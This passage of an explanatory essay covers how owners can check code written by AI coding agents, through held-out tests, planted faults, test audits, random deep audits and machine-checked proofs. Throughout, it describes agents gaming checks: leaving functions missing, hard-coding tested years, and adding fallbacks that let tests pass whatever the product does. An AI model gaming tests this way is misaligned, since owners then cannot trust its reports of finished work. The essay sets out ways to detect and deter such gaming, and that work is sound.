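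The improvement on the database is promising, but it was measured on only 11 held-out tests, so 26 points is about three tests. The gap may also have shrunk partly because the visible tests became more like the held-out ones. That is real progress on the combinations those tests cover, but weaker evidence of progress on others.

More tests also won't help if they all leave out the same thing. Carlini's compiler accepted invalid code after passing more than 900 tests that used valid programs. Adding a few invalid programs would have been more useful than adding another 900 valid ones.

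### Using the product and switching parts off

A reviewer can catch some gaming by using the work for its real purpose. Anyone who tried to use the incomplete libraries from Ma and colleagues' experiment in a separate application would have noticed the missing functions. The owner of the family-history program could import a real file from a relative and compare a few records with the original. This might take half an hour, and it requires someone who knows what the product is for.

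Another option is to disable part of the program and see whether anything fails, as Ma and colleagues did with the unused library code. An agent can do this in minutes. If every test still passes, either the program doesn't use that part or no test covers it, and the owner should want to know either way.

Each check is limited on its own. A real file might contain no one born on February 29, which would leave that case untested. Disabling the leap-year function would break two of its three tests, which shows that those tests depend on the function but not that it handles 1896 correctly.

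### Testing the tests

Developers can also plant small faults in a program, such as changing "less than" to "less than or equal to", to see whether its tests catch them. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements*, used this method to judge tests written by agents. The agents were given a requirement in ordinary language but couldn't see the code that implemented it. The team then ran each test on the real program and on copies with planted faults.

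Codex running the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote a passing test for 82.8% of the requirements, but only 33.8% of the requirements got a passing test that also caught every planted fault the developers' own test caught. That standard is strict, and the passing tests caught 91% of those faults on average. But lowering the threshold to 95% of the faults raised the success rate to only 53.9%.

Of the tests that passed but missed a fault, 77.9% had run a faulty line, so a coverage report, which lists the lines that tests have run, would give false reassurance. Some tests contained fallbacks that let a step pass whatever the product did. The agents couldn't run the hidden feature, so they may have added these fallbacks just to allow for uncertainty, though they could look like gaming.

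The agents' tests were incomplete mainly because the requirements left out information. In the sample that Qi and colleagues examined, 90% to 99% of each agent's incomplete tests missed something the requirement hadn't stated. For example, some requirements for a blockchain toolkit named a few fields of a response, while the developers' tests compared the whole response. When one of the researchers clarified this in 17 such requirements, the number of fully adequate tests GPT-6 Luna wrote rose from 2 to 14. A loose specification can therefore weaken the tests as well as the code.

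The tests are cheap to generate, averaging between 4 cents and $1.16 each, and the most expensive setup was not the best. Deciding what the requirement means takes more human effort.

Planting faults also doesn't reveal missing code. The leap-year function with the two-item list would do very well on this check, even though it gives the wrong answer for every other leap year. Changing 2000 to 2001 in the list would make the test for 2000 fail, and changing 2024 would make another test fail.

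Finding missing behavior requires new inputs. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) had agents look for inputs that official tests had missed on AtCoder, a programming-contest site. Each agent saw only a problem and one human solution, not the official tests or the programs under audit, and wrote up to 50 difficult inputs. The team then ran those inputs on 20,375 contestant programs that the site had accepted.

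Codex's inputs exposed 589 faulty programs (2.9%), and those of five agents together exposed 906 (4.4%). On programs that the site had rejected, the agents' tests caught 91.9% to 93.2% of logic bugs, compared with 93.6% for the official tests and about 83% for the same number of random inputs. The official tests are still the better single check, but running them alongside the agents' tests catches more bugs.

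An audit like this needs protection against false alarms. Xie and colleagues counted a failure only if eight independent human solutions agreed on the right answer and a separate program confirmed that the input was legal under the problem's rules. They dropped 1,094 programs that had failed only on illegal inputs. Without that step, the audit would have flagged more programs on illegal inputs than it confirmed as faulty on legal ones. A person reviewed a sample of 203 findings and overturned none.

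Contest problems state exactly which inputs are legal, but loose specifications often don't. If an auditing agent reports that the family-history program rejects February 29, 1500, the owner has to decide whether the program should accept dates from old calendars before anyone can call it a bug. The report can be useful even if it isn't a bug, because it raises a question the owner hadn't thought of.

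### Random deep audits

A team that can't examine every increment thoroughly can examine a few at random. An auditor might read all the code in an increment, write new tests for it and use it in a separate program. Because the choice is random, the agent can't predict which increments the team will audit.

Suppose 10 of 200 accepted increments are gamed, each increment has a 10% chance of being audited, and an audit always detects gaming. The chance of finding at least one gamed increment is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. But on average the audits find only one and leave nine undetected.

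| Chance of an audit | Chance of finding at least one | Gamed increments left on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 9.5 |
| 10% | 65% | 9 |
| 20% | 89% | 8 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 |

An audit program this size can reveal that an agent has a habit of gaming, but it removes few of the gamed increments unless a discovery leads to a wider search. Suppose the first discovery prompts the owner to search all the other increments for the same trick, and the search uncovers 80% of the remaining gamed ones. With a 10% audit rate, the average number of gamed increments left falls from 9 to about 4.6. Most of those come from the 35% of cases in which the audits find nothing and the owner never starts the search. The search would also find less if the agent had used a different trick each time.

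A clean audit does not rule out gaming. If 14% of increments were gamed, 20 random audits would still find none about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰). If the auditor recognizes only half of the gamed work, auditing 10% of increments catches no more of it than a perfect audit of 5%.

At an hour each, 20 audits take half a working week. That time is best spent where finding a problem would change what the owner does, for instance by showing that an agent can't be trusted with a certain kind of task. Audits may deter a human contractor who fears getting caught, but an agent won't learn from them unless someone tells it the results or its developer retrains it.

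### Machine-checked proof

A proof about a program can cover every possible input. Someone states a property of the program in a formal language, an agent writes a proof that the program has that property, and a small proof checker verifies each step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if the agent sometimes writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the agent has to try again.

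Proof is therefore unusual among checks the agent can see, because it stays reliable however many times the agent retries. This holds only if the agent can't change the property being proved. An agent that writes both the property and the proof could choose a trivial property, so a person has to read the property even if nobody reads the proof.

Proving properties of ordinary software used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, with help from the verification company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 places where a test program feeds data into a library. They show that these programs never crash, misuse memory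 or fail an internal check on any input under 64 megabytes, in a model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that the project turned existing fuzz tests, which feed a program unusual data to make it crash, into formal specifications. Claude therefore didn't need a person to write each property from scratch. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 processor instructions. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

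These results are impressive, but Claude could also prove that the leap-year function with the two-item list never crashes for any year, and the function would still miss the great-grandmother born in 1896. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls this kind of flaw a logic bug, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. Such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

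The owner could catch it with a stronger property, requiring that for every year, the function answers "yes" exactly when the year is divisible by 4 but not by 100, or is divisible by 400. No list of years could satisfy that. OpenNET reports a proof of this stronger kind, that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code follows its published standard. That standard had already been written, but the owner of the family-history program would have to know the leap-year rule. Even a proof that the function follows the rule would not cover the calendar in use in 1500.

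Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people should name the exact properties proved instead of calling software "formally verified". He notes that people still have to trust the definitions and the model of the machine, and an error in either can invalidate the result. A bug report is easier to confirm, because anyone can run the failing case. He also doubts that a single notion of correctness exists for things like user interfaces.

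The choice of machine model is becoming less restrictive. RISC-V is much less common than the x86 processors in most PCs and servers, but *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents the first published machine-checked proof that covers a complete 64-bit x86 Linux program.

### What to settle before work starts

All these checks depend on someone knowing what to require, and an owner who starts with a loose specification has put off working that out. The owner doesn't have to settle every requirement at once, but the most important ones to write down early are those whose violation wouldn't show in a demo.

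| Question for the family-history program | When to settle it | Would a demo show a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| How the tree looks and what the buttons say | During iteration | Yes, immediately |
| Who can see records of living relatives | Before work starts | No, if the owner only uses their own account |
| What happens to a file with an impossible date | Before work starts | No, if the demo uses a valid file |
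| Whether an import can lose a record | Before work starts | No, because nobody sees a missing record |

In his essay for O'Reilly, Eisele also varies the amount of specification with the type of work. Data transformations and connections between systems are easy to constrain and test, so a detailed specification is soon worth the effort. For exploratory work, he prefers to specify boundaries rather than outcomes: what must be true, what must never happen, what evidence the agent must provide, and which decisions need a person.

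A good boundary can catch problems that nobody predicted. The owner could write, "Every record in an imported file must end up either in the program or on a list of refused records that the user sees." This rule doesn't mention leap years, but the first time someone imported the great-grandmother's record, her name would appear on the list, and the user could complain that day instead of discovering months later that she was missing. The ancestor born on February 29, 1500 would appear there too, even though nobody had thought about old calendars. The owner can test this rule with a simple count, but it wouldn't catch a record imported with the wrong date, so the owner also needs to compare some imported records with the originals.

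This kind of specification allows the learning that Beck and Zaninotto value, because an owner can redesign the tree ten times without changing the rule about lost records. Eisele also advises removing detailed plans once the code and tests express them, because an agent may try to follow an outdated plan as well as the current code. The parts worth keeping are those that code expresses badly, such as business reasons, safety constraints and things the product should not do.

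The owner also has to decide which increments to verify before building on them. A thorough check is worthwhile when the chance that it catches a defect, multiplied by the time an early catch saves, exceeds the time the check takes. In the earlier example, catching the leap-year flaw at review instead of ten increments later saved 145 minutes, so a 10-minute check would be worthwhile if it had more than a 7% chance of catching such a defect (10/145). For a new logo that nothing else depends on, an early catch saves almost no time, so a glance is enough. The owner should test the leap-year function with unfamiliar years before asking for the file import, because a mistake in the import could lose people's records.
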